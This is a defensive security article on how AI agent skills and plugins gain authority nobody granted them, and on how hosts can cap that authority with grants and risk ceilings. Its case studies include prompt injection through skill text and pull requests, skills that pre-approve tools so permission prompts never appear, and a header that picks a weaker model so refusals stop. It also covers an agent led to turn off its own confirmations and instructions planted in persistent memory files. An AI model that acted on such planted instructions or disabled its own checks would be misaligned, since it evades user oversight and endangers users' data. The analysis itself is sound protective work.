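# Keeping AI agent skills and plugins from raising their own authority

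## Skills, plugins and the authority they use

An AI agent is a program in which a language model does a task by calling software tools. It reads and edits files, runs commands and queries web services, and uses the results to choose its next step. The software around the model, called the host, loads the model's instructions and carries out the tool calls. Hosts include Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

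People add skills and plugins to teach an agent a particular kind of job. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and data. A plugin is an installable package that may contain skills, tool connections, automatic commands and settings. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen products have since adopted it and community marketplaces list hundreds of thousands of skills.

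A skill's authority is the set of actions it can cause on particular files, programs, network addresses and accounts. A skill escalates its own authority when it gains more through its metadata, instructions, code or updates without a valid new grant from the user, the operator or the host. Finding where this can happen takes some knowledge of how a skill in a folder on disk comes to cause actions on a machine.

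### What a skill contains

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a single file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header of named fields, called the frontmatter, and continues as ordinary prose with no restrictions on format. Scripts, reference documents and templates may sit beside it. Take an invented skill that drafts release notes, the summary of changes that a software team publishes with each new version. Its header might look like this:

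```yaml
name: release-notes
description: Drafts release notes from the project's history. Use when preparing a new version.
allowed-tools: Read Bash(git:*)
```

The specification defines six header fields in all. The prose below the header tells the agent to run a bundled script, `collect.py`, which gathers the changes since the last version. It then tells the agent to read the description of each merged pull request (a proposed code change), written by whoever proposed the change, and to write a draft to one file.

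| Field | Required | Content | Bearing on authority |
| - | - | - | - |
| `name` | Yes | Up to 64 lowercase letters, numbers and hyphens, matching the folder's name | None |
| `description` | Yes | Up to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it | Influences when the agent loads the skill |
| `license` | No | A license name or the name of a license file | None |
| `compatibility` | No | Up to 500 characters on needs such as system packages or network access | Describes needs, grants nothing |
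| `metadata` | No | Any further names and values | None defined |
| `allowed-tools` | No | A space-separated list of pre-approved tools, marked experimental | Depends on the host |

The developer Simon Willison, who read the whole document in a few minutes when it came out, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified" in *Agent Skills* (Willison, 2025). The standard has no field for listing the files, network addresses or accounts that a skill will touch. An author can write `risk: low` under `metadata`, but the standard gives that entry no meaning, and a host that treated it as a safety rating would be relying on the author's own assessment of the skill.

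### From installation to action

Installing a skill usually means copying its folder to a place where the host looks for skills. When a session starts, the host scans those places and gives the model a list of each skill's name and description, which takes about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. At this point, the model has only the release-notes skill's name and description.

Then a user asks for the notes to version 2.4. According to the Agent Skills guide for people who build hosts, most implementations leave the matching to the model's judgment and do no keyword detection. The model finds that the description fits and loads the rest of SKILL.md. Supporting files stay on disk until the instructions send the agent to them. This staged loading, known as progressive disclosure, saves space in the model's working context, but it also means the model can act on a bundled script's result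 without having seen the code. Li and colleagues point out that when an agent runs such a script, only the output comes back.

Everything so far has been text, but the model now issues a tool call, a structured request to run `collect.py`. The host compares the call with its permission settings and then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. If the call goes ahead, the operating system starts a process under an account whose rights determine which files the process can open. The instructions in SKILL.md can therefore request an action, but the host and the operating system determine whether it can happen. Suppose the author had also written "publish the notes on the company website" in SKILL.md. Without network access or the website's credentials, the instruction would have no effect. With both, it might well work, even though the header never mentioned publishing.

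Some parts of a skill reach the host without going through the model. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents two such routes in Claude Code. SKILL.md can contain a command that the host runs while preparing the text, before the model has read any of the instructions, so the model receives only the command's output. A skill can also register hooks, which are commands that the host runs automatically at set events for the rest of the session. The host checks embedded commands against its permission rules before running them, and in its ordinary modes it abandons the skill if a command lacks permission. But the `allowed-tools` line in the skill's own header can grant that permission, unless a separate rule denies the command or requires the host to ask the user first.

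Plugins add more routes of this kind. A plugin can include its own hooks and connect the agent to servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI applications to outside software. These servers may run on the user's machine with the user's access.

### The meaning of "allowed-tools"

The specification describes `allowed-tools` as "pre-approved tools the skill may use" and warns that support may vary between implementations. Pre-approval lets a skill use the listed tools without asking the user. Despite its name, the field does not restrict tools that the author left off the list.

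Anthropic specifies that in Claude Code, the agent can use the listed tools without a permission prompt during the turn that invokes the skill, and the grant lapses when the user sends the next message. The agent can still call every other tool under the normal settings. Rules that deny an action or require the user's approval override the list. However, Claude Code's check on whether the user trusts a folder does not cover this field, so a skill in a newly downloaded repository gets its pre-approvals even in an unattended run. Anthropic warns that a skill "can grant itself broad tool access". An organization can make Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills.

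An honest author can easily request more authority than a skill needs, as in the release-notes header. The skill needs `git log` to read the project's history. The header's pattern, `Bash(git:*)`, which is also an example in the specification, covers every command that begins with `git`, including `git push`, which uploads changes to a shared server.

The field has the same meaning in GitHub Copilot, which requires confirmation only for tools not on the list. GitHub advises against pre-approving the shell unless the user has reviewed the skill and its scripts and fully trusts their source. Brainwires, a small software library for agents, instead uses the list to restrict which tools a skill can call. Red Hat, the enterprise software company, likewise described the field in March 2026 as a way to limit the tools available to an agent, the reverse of how Claude Code and Copilot treat it. Microsoft's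 *Use Agent Skills in VS Code* omits the field from its table of header fields and doesn't explain how the editor handles it.

Support for the field has also changed within a single company. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK* stated that the field had no effect in the Agent SDK, the company's kit for building agents. By November Anthropic was listing it as one of two ways to pre-approve tools there. This makes an example in Li and colleagues out of date. They used the difference between Claude Code and the SDK to show that a declaration can take effect in one place and not in another. Their general point still holds, because the specification still has no rule for enforcing the field. The same declaration can widen a skill's authority on one host and narrow it on another, so a platform cannot rely on it as a limit.

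Li and colleagues describe the gap using two sets, where *A* is all the actions open to the agent and *D* is the actions that a skill declares in its description and header. The specification does not require *D* to be complete or require a host to confine the skill to *D*, so the actions in *A* but not in *D* stay open to every installed skill. Li and colleagues also argue that installing a skill grants it all of *A* in every later session without asking the user again. This is not true of all hosts. Copilot, for example, still asks before it uses an unlisted tool. They further claim that the specification places an active skill at "operator level", with more authority than a user's later requests. The specification contains no such clause, and the weight a skill's text carries depends on the model and the host.

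### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

On a developer's laptop, *A* is often close to everything the developer can do, because a program inherits the rights of the account that starts it. Ambient authority is power that a program has through its account, without a grant for the task at hand. Red Hat notes that scripts in a skill run with the agent's permissions, which are often the same as the user's. The script `collect.py` needs the project's history for the release notes, but it could also open the developer's private keys and cloud passwords and send them elsewhere.

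Ambient authority causes problems even when no program is malicious. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had the right to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The write succeeded because the compiler had the right to change that file, although the user did not, and the compiler could not distinguish the rights it used for itself from those it used for the user.

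An agent running the release-notes skill is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the developer's authority and reads pull-request descriptions that strangers may have written. If one of those descriptions contains a sentence addressed to the agent, the agent may copy the contents of a private file, which the stranger could never have opened, into notes that the team then publishes. The access check fails to prevent this because it tests only whether the agent could read the file. The fix is to remove the agent's access to private files while it writes release notes.

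### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

That repair applies least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The release-notes skill needs only to read one project's history and pull requests and to write one file. Red Hat proposes a similar rule for agents, that they should never hold permissions the user lacks and should ideally hold only a subset derived from the task, but it treats deriving that subset automatically as an open problem. Least privilege doesn't prevent all harm. A stranger's text could still put a false statement into the draft, because the skill has to be able to write the draft.

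Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also contains the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. A host may check the command to start `collect.py`, but the script may then open a thousand files, and the host's permission code checks none of them. Only the operating system, or a sandbox built on it, can check each one. The Agent SDK setting that lists which skills the model may invoke is a small example of the same gap, and Anthropic accurately described it as "a context filter, not a sandbox". The SDK hides unlisted skills and rejects attempts to invoke them, but their files remain on disk, where the agent's file-reading and shell tools can still reach them.

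James Anderson named the component that should do the checking, the reference monitor, in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every protected action, cannot be altered by what it checks, and is small enough to verify. A line in SKILL.md such as "never push to the shared server" meets none of these requirements, because the skill's publisher controls the file and the line takes effect only if the model follows it. Permission code in the host does better, but it fails the second requirement if `collect.py` can edit the host's settings file. An operating-system sandbox around the script comes closest, although modern operating systems are large and therefore hard to verify.

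### Requests, grants, ceilings and approvals

Much confusion about skills comes from treating four things as one permission. A permission request, or manifest, is the skill's own declaration of the authority it needs, and it grants nothing. A grant is authority that the user, operator or host has given and recorded where the skill cannot change it. A risk ceiling is the highest risk level the host permits the skill, whatever the skill claims about itself. The risk level is the host's rating of how much harm an action could do. An approval is a person's consent to a particular action.

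The release-notes skill's author requests access to the project's history, the pull requests and one output file, and the operator grants all of it. The operator also sets a ceiling that allows changes inside the project folder but forbids publishing anything from the machine. Below that ceiling, the operator sets an approval threshold, the risk level at which a person must start confirming each action. Here, the developer has to agree before the agent overwrites an existing file. If the author requests permission for version 2 of the skill to publish the notes itself, the grant, the ceiling and the threshold stay the same. Even if the developer clicks "yes" to publication, the agent still cannot publish, because publication is above the ceiling.

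Products draw these lines in different places. In Claude Code and Copilot, `allowed-tools` turns an author's request into a grant without anyone approving it, unless another rule intervenes. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation distinguishes two mechanisms. A sandbox enforced by the operating system limits what the agent can touch, typically to the current workspace, and an approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask. The sandbox resembles a risk ceiling, but a user may be able to override it. OpenAI defines an approval request as Codex asking to allow a restricted action, which suggests that a user's consent can permit something the default limits would have blocked. Under a strict risk ceiling, an approval could not do this, because only whoever set the ceiling can raise it.

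### Who may be hostile or mistaken

A limit on skills has to hold against several parties, the first of which is the skill's author. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can publish under any identity, since no marketplace ties publication to a verified one, and can inflate download counts to look popular. A skill can also arrive without a marketplace, inside a repository the user has just copied. Here, Agent Skills suggests that hosts load project skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. The threat model should also include honest authors, as the overbroad `git` pattern shows.

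An attacker can take over an author's account and publish a new version of a skill, or the original author can change the skill after many people have installed it. If the host ties its approval to the skill's name rather than to the exact contents the user reviewed, the new version keeps that approval. Attackers have already used marketplaces and updates in these ways.

Even a sound skill can read dangerous content. In an attack known as prompt injection, text that a model takes in as data can act as an instruction. Red Hat observes that there is no standard technique for reliably separating the two, comparable to prepared statements for database queries. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822, about one in eight, referred to untrusted external sources of instructions. Such a reference does not prove abuse, but whoever controls the external page can change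 what the agent reads after every review of the skill has finished.

The agent itself may also load the wrong skill, misread a clear instruction or take a shortcut that nobody suggested. Li and colleagues leave attacks on the model outside their analysis, which is reasonable for a study of the skill format. Someone who runs a platform has less freedom to do so, because a `git push` caused by the model's mistake does the same damage as one planned by a hostile author. The user and the operator who issue grants remain trusted, as do the host and the operating system that enforce them. If an attacker already controls the host, no setting inside it can restrict a skill.

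## How skills and plugins have gained authority nobody gave them

A skill escalates its authority only when it removes a prompt, changes a setting or obtains a power that nobody granted. Reports on malicious skills tend to describe such cases in the same words as those where a skill does harm with powers the agent already had.

### Telling abuse from escalation

Suppose the script in the release-notes skill copies the developer's private keys to a stranger's server. If the agent's account can already open the keys and reach the network, the script has gained no new authority. It has abused ambient authority, and the fix is to remove the account's access to the keys or the network. Now suppose the host normally asks the developer before running any network command, but a line in the skill's header turns that prompt off. The account has the same rights as before, but network commands no longer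 need the developer's consent. The fix in this case is to keep control of the prompt somewhere the skill cannot change it.

The way to classify a case is to compare the actions a skill could cause before and after it, and to ask who granted any new ones. The answer shows which control to repair but not how severe the damage was, since a skill that steals using powers it already had can do far more harm than one that skips a single approval prompt.

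VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) began a series of posts on skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. VirusTotal, which Google owns, scans for malware and sells paid versions of its service to companies. The second post analyzed five skills to illustrate five techniques. Under the test above, these techniques are classified as follows.

| The skill's cover | What it did | Class | Reason |
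| - | - | - | - |
| Prediction-market prices | Opened a live command session for an outsider | Abuse | The session had only the rights of the agent's account |
| Weather data | Sent the user's stored service keys to an outside address | Abuse | The agent could already read the keys and use the network |
| "Collective consciousness" for agents | Directed the agent to recruit other agents and contact a server every four hours | Borderline | It used the agent's ordinary scheduler, but for standing work that no user had set |
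| Weather report | Tried to add an attacker's key to the machine's list of accepted logins | Escalation | The login would work without the agent or the skill |
| "The first AI religion" | Added its text to files the agent loads in every session | Escalation | The text stays in force after the user deletes the skill |

The weather-report skill needed no extra permission to change the login list, because agents in containers often run with full administrative rights. The change still counts as escalation, since it would give the attacker ongoing access that neither the user nor the operator had granted. VirusTotal called the skill a proof of concept, and the login would work only on a machine running a remote-login service that an outsider can reach.

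### ClawHavoc

The best-known campaign against skill users needed almost no escalation. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that ClawHavoc placed more than 300 malicious skills on one marketplace, ClawHub, the public collection of OpenClaw skills. The security vendor Koi audited 2,857 skills there and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, according to iTnews' *Under malware threat, runaway AI agent project OpenClaw turns to Google's VirusTotal*. In the same weeks, VirusTotal traced 314 malicious skills to one publisher, probably part of the same campaign.

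The skills posed as tools for finance, cryptocurrency or social media and presented a password-stealing program as a routine setup step. The program collected browser credentials, stored passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

By the test above, this is abuse, because the program ran with rights that the user or the agent already had. On OpenClaw, those rights cover nearly the whole machine unless the user sets up a sandbox. The attackers did not have to disable a prompt. In the example VirusTotal published, no antivirus engine flagged the skill package, because it contained almost no code, only directions for fetching the harmful program from elsewhere. The stolen passwords did give the attackers new power over other accounts, and a stolen system password could lead to administrator rights on the machine. Those would be later escalations by the attackers, made possible by a skill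 that had stayed within the agent's authority.

Admission to the marketplace was the first control to fail. Snyk, which sells software-security tools, found that publishing on ClawHub required only one instruction file and a week-old GitHub account, with no code signing or security review. OpenClaw responded in February by adding a button for reporting suspicious skills and then by sending every published skill to VirusTotal. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub automatically approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks downloads of malicious ones and rescans all skills daily. The maintainers called the scanning "not a silver bullet".

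Scanning reduces the number of hostile skills that users encounter, but one that passes still has the same powers over the machine. VirusTotal's other advice, to run agents in a sandbox and keep sensitive credentials away from them, limits those powers directly. Attackers have exploited the same weakness since ClawHavoc. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported a campaign on another marketplace, skills.sh, in which attackers added credential theft only after their cloned skills had gained users. This was also abuse, because the agents could already read the credentials.

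### Metadata that removes a prompt

Escalation through a skill's header is easier to demonstrate than to find in real use. In *What's the 'Matter' with Skills?*, Evans (2026), who works for the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, tested whether the `allowed-tools` field could switch off permission prompts in Claude Code. The test skill summarised a web page and then contacted a second address that the task did not require. Claude Code showed a permission prompt before fetching the page but not before making the second request, because the skill's header had pre-approved the command.

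The permission prompt failed. The demonstration only sent a message to a test server, but a hostile author could use the same gap to send out private data. Evans reports no reply or fix from Anthropic, and there may be no defect to patch, since Anthropic documents pre-approval as a feature. Earlier researchers who tried the field had still seen prompts, so Evans suspected that the behaviour had since changed. A platform that tested the prompt only on an older version could therefore be relying on a result that no longer holds.

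Installing the skill could fairly be read as consent only if the user had seen the pre-approval line. Evans found that Claude Code's menu showed only each skill's name and description. The pages of ClawHub and skills.sh also left out the other header fields unless the visitor opened the raw file, and the security tools on those sites did not flag the pre-approval. A careful user could read everything on the page and still not know that the skill would run commands without asking. The line is also the skill author's request, so it cannot count as permission from the user.

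Claude Code's deny rules, or the setting that makes it ignore the field, can fix the problem without a patch. Evans recommends letting organizations block individual header fields, which would also address two other findings.

Claude Code lets a skill's header choose the model and its effort level. In early trials, the model sometimes refused the planted instructions and warned the user. Evans then had the header select a less capable model at low effort, and the refusals stopped. This let the skill's author choose the model that would judge the instructions, so a platform that relies on refusals as a safeguard would lose that safeguard. It is not strictly an escalation of authority, because the skill's permissions did not change. The header can also increase the user's costs. One page summary cost $0.0274 with a small model at low effort and $0.1451 with a large model at high effort, more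 than five times as much. These are single runs, but they show that a skill can spend more of the user's money without the user choosing to.

### Changes to the host's settings

A header's pre-approval in Claude Code is short-lived, but a change to the host's settings can remove prompts until somebody notices.

GitHub Copilot had a flaw of this kind in 2025, listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text planted in material Copilot read could lead the agent to edit its own settings in the Visual Studio Code editor and turn off confirmations. This was possible because Copilot could write to files in the project folder without asking, including the one that contained the confirmation setting. With confirmations off, an attacker's text could make the agent run commands on the developer's machine. Microsoft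 released a fix in August 2025.

Rehberger's attack did not require a skill, but a skill's instructions reach the model in much the same way as other text. The attack was a plain escalation. The program could change the controls meant to restrict it, which violates the second requirement of a reference monitor. Claude Code did better on this point in Evans's tests. In some cases, it still asked before changing project settings files even though the skill's header had pre-approved writing. But when the header pre-approved shell access, Evans could get around that protection by using the shell to start a second session of the agent with its permission checks turned off.

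A host can also undermine its own control by doing things in the wrong order. When a user starts Claude Code in a new folder, a dialog lets them choose whether to trust the folder's contents. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) records that in versions before 1.0.111, a bug in this dialog allowed a project's code to run before the user accepted. Starting Claude Code in an untrusted folder was enough to trigger it. This was an escalation because the code ran without the required consent. The bug applied to project code in general, so a fix that covered only skills would have been too narrow.

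INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 or 8.8 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. The score describes what an attacker could do with the flaw, and an assessment dated 3 October 2025 in MITRE's record lists exploitation as "none". Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) notes that users on the standard automatic update have received the fix, while those who update manually have to install it.

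Attackers use project settings in practice. Google Cloud describes a code editor settings file written to make a developer's machine download and run outside code when the developer opened the project folder. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, confirmed that the file was malicious, and Google linked it to a known group of attackers. The file came with a project, not a skill. It raised its own authority only if it ran before the developer agreed to trust the folder; otherwise, it abused authority it already had.

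### A lesson from an older kind of plugin

The order of checks matters even more when one program with plugins starts another. Yarn, a package manager that fetches the libraries a JavaScript project needs, had plugins before coding agents existed. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) reports that on a machine with Yarn 3.0 or later, Claude Code could run a project's code through Yarn plugins before the user had accepted the trust dialog. This again required the user to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder.

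This gave a Yarn plugin more authority, because its code ran before the user had agreed to run anything from the project. The account's rights had not changed. Yarn loaded its plugins by its own rules, which broke the assumption that a dialog in Claude Code governed everything Claude Code started. Anthropic patched this path in version 1.0.39, but the more general bug in the same dialog remained until 1.0.111.

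A platform for skills has the same problem. It has to show its consent screen before any program runs that might load something from the folder, including older tools whose plugin systems its builders did not design. Checking only the skill folder would have missed the Yarn plugin.

Snyk describes three other package-manager risks that carry over to skills: attackers publish under names that resemble popular ones, maintainers turn hostile, and "setup" instructions replace install scripts as a way to deliver malware. Snyk considers skills worse in one respect because they inherit the agent's full permissions by default. A Yarn plugin also does harm by running code, whereas a skill may need only a sentence that the model follows.

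### Instructions that outlast the skill

Many agents keep notes between sessions in memory files, which they load along with their standing instructions. A skill that writes to one of these files can keep influencing the agent after the user deletes the skill.

Evans found that Claude Code asked before most file writes but not before writes to a project's memory. The test skill used this gap to store an instruction that made the agent add unwanted code to every web page it later wrote in the project. The skill did not need to pre-approve the writing tool. Evans showed that the instruction persisted after the skill was changed and after it was removed, and reports no fix for this finding either.

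In OpenClaw, skills could use the same route through the files that describe the agent's personality and rules of conduct. The skill presented as an AI religion had users run an installer that placed reminders in those files. Its author described it as benign, and VirusTotal treated it chiefly as a demonstration that a skill could rewrite the agent's long-term instructions. Another sample was disguised as a read-only check of an agent's memory for hidden text, but it contained hidden text telling the agent to save a new standing instruction.

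Whether this is escalation is debatable, because adding a sentence to a memory file doesn't give the skill access to any new files or tools. If the host enforces its permission prompts in code, a stored instruction to "always run commands without asking" doesn't disable them. But the user loaded the skill for one job, perhaps with few permissions, and its instructions now accompany every later job, including those for which the user has granted many more. Nobody authorized the skill to influence those jobs. On a host where the model alone decides when to ask for permission, the stored instruction can also stop it from asking, which is clearly escalation.

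The fix is to treat these files as part of the control system. In February, VirusTotal advised making them unchangeable by default, monitoring them for edits and reviewing each edit like code. In October, it said that no skill should modify them without the user's explicit approval, and extended this rule to the equivalent files in Claude Code and the Cursor editor. *Weaponizing autonomy*, from the security vendor ThreatDown, warns that injected instructions may survive indefinitely after the skill is gone, so an incident team must also read the memory files by hand during clean-up.

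### What the surveys can and cannot count

Documented cases show that these routes exist, but published survey figures for how common they are differ by a factor of more than fifty. The figures come from Koi's audit, Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study by the antivirus company ESET covered in Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026), and VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). All four firms sell security products. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

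| Survey | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
| - | - | - | - |
| Koi, early 2026 (iTnews) | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk, early 2026 | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 76 confirmed payloads | 1.9%, at one payload per skill |
| ESET, to May 2026 (Help Net Security) | Almost 900,000 | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October 2026 | 35,878 submitted for scanning | 6,637 | 18.5% |

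Much of the spread comes from what each firm looked at. Koi examined one marketplace during a campaign, and 335 of its 341 cases appeared to belong to that campaign. ESET's collection grew from 60,000 skills in March to almost 900,000 in May. Its count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but their share fell from about 1% to 0.3%, so the rise reflects the larger number of skills scanned more than any change in how dangerous a typical skill was. The firms' definitions also affect the figures. Snyk found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of its sample, seven times the share with a confirmed malicious payload, but such an issue may be an honest author's mistake.

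VirusTotal's 18.5% is the highest share and the easiest to misread, because its sample consists of skills that somebody submitted. Some probably arrived through ClawHub's routine scanning and others because a person was already suspicious, so the sample represents neither the skills on offer nor the skills people use. It also contains near-copies. Fourteen of the malicious skills had the same kind of hidden line that registered the agent with an outside hub, and several others shared a single command. A few were researchers' demonstrations with harmless payloads. So 6,637 is the number of files that VirusTotal's own analysis judged malicious, not the number of attackers, installations or victims. Install counts would not show how many people were affected either. Zenity Labs, another vendor, attributed 1.7 million installs to one family of cloned skills on skills.sh, but that is a running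 total of installs, not a count of separate users.

The survey is more informative about how malicious skills work. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of them, only plain-language instructions in the documentation. A platform that inspects only scripts would have nothing to inspect in most of these cases. VirusTotal also found that 90 skills, 1.4% of the malicious ones, hid their instructions from human readers. It calls that figure a lower bound because it counted a skill only when its analysis had flagged the hidden passage itself. In most of the others, a reviewer who opened the files could have seen the harmful text, although it might have looked routine.

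None of the four surveys separates escalation from abuse. VirusTotal came closest because it saw skills that told the agent to write to its memory or configuration files. It chose not to count them because legitimate skills mention the same files, and simple rules could not reliably tell the two apart.

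## Setting a risk ceiling and working out what a skill may do

The test for escalation compares what a skill could do before and after an event, so the host needs a record of what it originally permitted. To build this record, the host lists the actions a skill might cause and the objects they affect, and rates how much harm each could do. The organization and the user set risk ceilings, and the host combines these with the skill's request and the grants.

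### Rating actions and their objects

The examples below use five risk levels: 0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for running programs, 3 for using the network and 4 for destructive actions. The order comes from *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an experimental agent host built around these levels. If a separate job has already saved the pull-request descriptions to a file in the project, the host's list for the release-notes skill might start like this.

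| Action | Object | Level |
| - | - | - |
| Read | The project's history and the saved pull-request descriptions | 0 |
| Write | The draft, `RELEASE-NOTES.md` | 1 |
| Run | `collect.py` | 2 |
| Send | The finished notes, to the company website | 3 |
| Delete | An earlier version, on the shared server | 4 |

A host has to consider what a tool acts on as well as the tool itself, or it will get the first row wrong. The agent uses the same tool to read the project's history and the developer's private keys. If the host rated both uses 0, it would be treating the theft of a key as harmless. It has to rate the key files higher or deny access to them altogether.

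*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) gives three usable criteria for rating tools: whether an action can be undone, whether people outside can see its effect, and whether it transfers anything of value. Two people rated 100 tools this way, and any tool they disagreed on took the higher level, because overrating a tool adds an authorization step, while underrating it can expose a dangerous action.

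Level 2 is the hardest to assign. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that even an accurate list of a skill's tools can't establish the limits of what a shell or script does. Once running, `collect.py` could open a network connection (level 3) or delete files (level 4). A rating of 2 is correct only if something outside the script blocks connections and deletions. Otherwise, the host should rate running the script at 4, the level of the worst action the script could take.

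### What a permission request should name

The skill's author writes the request, and the standard `allowed-tools` field is too coarse to express it precisely. The security vendor grith, which sells a proxy that supervises coding agents, observes in *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* that `Read` doesn't specify any paths, and `Bash(git:*)` doesn't specify a repository, a remote server or a credential. If the operator has granted access to one folder, the host can't tell from `Read` whether the skill needs only that folder or the whole disk.

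A useful request names the files a skill will read and write, the programs it will start, the network addresses it will contact and the credentials it will use. The release-notes skill's request could look like this, in an invented syntax:

```yaml
requests:
  read:
    - ./.git/**
    - ./pull-requests.json
  write:
    - ./RELEASE-NOTES.md
  run:
    - git log
    - python3 collect.py
  connect: []
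  credentials: []
  highest-risk: 2
```

The entry `git log` replaces the header's overbroad `git` pattern. A credential entry would contain only a label, never the secret itself. For enforcement, grith adds that any program a listed program starts must stay within the same limits, since otherwise a skill could use `python3` to get around the list. It also requires the host to block and record any attempt by a skill to do something it didn't declare. *SkillGuard* (2026) also keeps its permission categories independent of any host's tool names, so that a request still works when the names change.

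OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, has proposed a shared format along these lines. The manifest in its *Universal Skill Format v1.0* covers file paths, network addresses, shell access and tools. It can also list files the skill must not write to, and OWASP's example lists the OpenClaw memory and personality files that malicious skills have tried to change. OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top10 v0.5* rates over-privileged skills as a High risk and says the key mitigation is a manifest that requests only the privileges the skill needs.

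However, the proposed format also requires a `risk_tier` field in the skill's own manifest. OWASP intends it to support automated governance and approvals, but like a `risk: low` entry in the standard header, it is only the author's assessment. The manifest's digital signature identifies who signed the rating but doesn't verify that it is right.

Requests can also lose detail when someone converts a skill from one platform's format to another's. OWASP's *AST10 — Cross-Platform Reuse* gives the example of a list of permitted network addresses that becomes `network: true`. A host that treats the request as a grant would then give the skill access to the whole network. The host can prevent this by keeping its own record of permitted addresses and checking the request against it.

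### Combining the request with grants and denials

A skill's effective authority is what remains after the host has applied every limit. Let *R* be the set of actions in the request, *G*₁ the organization's grant and *G*₂ the user's grant. Let *L* be the set of actions rated at or below the effective ceiling, and *N* the set of denied actions. Each member of these sets is an action on a particular object, such as writing to `RELEASE-NOTES.md`. The effective authority *E* is then:

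*E* = (*R* ∩ *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ *L*) − *N*

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action must be in all four sets to be in *E*. When version 2 of the release-notes skill adds publishing to its request, *R* grows but *E* doesn't, because neither grant covers publishing. If the author removes an action from the request, *E* shrinks. A skill can therefore use its request to narrow its authority but never to widen it. If the skill hands work to another agent, that agent can also receive no more than *E*.

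Denials make it practical to write broad grants with exceptions. A user might grant read access to the whole project folder while the organization denies access to one file of passwords inside it. Without *N*, the grant would have to list every other file.

The grants and the ceiling can each block actions that the other allows by mistake. Suppose nobody has saved the pull-request descriptions, so the skill must fetch them over the network, and the organization and the user raise their ceilings to 3. The new ceiling would also allow publishing the notes, which is a level 3 action, but the grants still block it because they cover only reading from the code-hosting service. Conversely, an operator might carelessly copy `Bash(git:*)` from the skill's header into a grant. A ceiling of 2 would still block `git push`, as long as the host rates the command by its effect on the network and not as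 just another program.

### The lowest ceiling applies

When several parties set a ceiling, the effective ceiling is the lowest one. Suppose the organization's ceiling is 3, the user has set 2 for the current session, and the skill requests 4. The effective ceiling is min(3, 2, 4) = 2. The skill can read, write and run programs if the grants also allow it, but it can't use the network or take destructive actions.

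If the skill rewrites its request to 9, the effective ceiling is min(3, 2, 9), which is still 2. The host doesn't need to detect the change or determine whether it was malicious. If the skill requests 1, the effective ceiling drops to 1. This is harmless and may be useful, since a careful author can give up authority the skill doesn't need.

Other ways of combining the same numbers break this property:

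| Rule | Skill requests 1 | Skill requests 4 | Skill requests 9 |
| - | - | - | - |
| Lowest ceiling applies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest ceiling applies | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Last setting applies, with the skill read last | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Taking the highest number lets any one party raise the limit for everyone, including the skill. Even a skill that requests 1 ends up with 3, which ignores the user's choice of 2. Letting the last setting win is an easy mistake because configuration systems often work that way, with a project's settings overriding the user's and the user's overriding the defaults. That is convenient for a font size, but here it means that the last file the host reads sets the ceiling, and that file may have come with the skill.

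The minimum rule works only if the skill can't change the host's numbers. If the session ceiling sits in a project file that the agent can edit, as Copilot's confirmation setting did in 2025, a skill can change it from 2 to 4. The effective ceiling then becomes 3, because only the organization's limit still constrains the skill. A user who needs a level 3 action for one job should get a temporary exception from whoever is responsible for the ceiling, and the host should record the exception outside the project.

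Missing values need as much care as high ones. A plugin update may add a tool that nobody has rated, or a request may contain a word where the host expects a number. A host that treats a missing rating as 0 classes an unknown tool as harmless. A similar failure can happen by accident. In JavaScript, the function that picks the smallest of several numbers returns "not a number" if one of them is undefined, and comparing any rating with that value gives false. If the ceiling is calculated this way, a check written as "refuse if the rating is above the ceiling" would refuse nothing, while one written as "allow only if the rating is at or below the ceiling" would refuse everything, which is safer.

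The host should therefore refuse an unrated action or send it for review, where someone other than the skill's author must rate it. A user's click on "allow" isn't enough, because nobody can tell whether an unrated action is above the ceiling.

### Permitted actions that leak data together

A ceiling applies to one action at a time, but some harm comes from combining actions. With a ceiling of 3, a skill might be allowed to read a file of customer records and to contact an outside server. Each action has legitimate uses, but a skill that does both can leak the records. Lowering the ceiling to 2 would prevent the leak, but it would also block every useful network request.

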